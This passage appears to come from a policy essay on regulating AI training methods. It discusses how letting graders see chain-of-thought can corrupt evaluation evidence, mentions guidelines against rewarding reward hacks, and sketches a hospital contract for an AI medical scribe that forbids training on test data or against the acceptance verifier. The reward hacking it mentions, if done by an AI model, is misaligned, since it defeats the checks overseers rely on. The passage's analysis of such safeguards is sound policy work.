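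Some training practices, such as letting a grader see the chain of thought, also spoil the evidence people would use to judge the resulting model. Later tests of the model's answers may not reveal the damage. OpenAI's guidelines against this practice and against rewarding reward hacks come closer to a rule about training method than anything in the European texts. But they only cover practices to avoid, so developers can still adopt a better technique.

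The reply supports narrow prohibitions of this kind much better than it supports a duty to use verified rewards. The proof example doesn't support such a duty either, because a formal proof checks the answer regardless of how the developer trained the model.

A hospital buying an AI medical scribe could already use its contract to set a maximum rate of serious errors among accepted notes and a minimum share of notes accepted, both measured by clinicians on the hospital's own recent consultations. The supplier would have to repeat the test for every new version and disclose which checks it had used as rewards in training. The only rule about training the contract would need is that the supplier must never train the model on the test consultations or against the verifier that decides which notes to accept.
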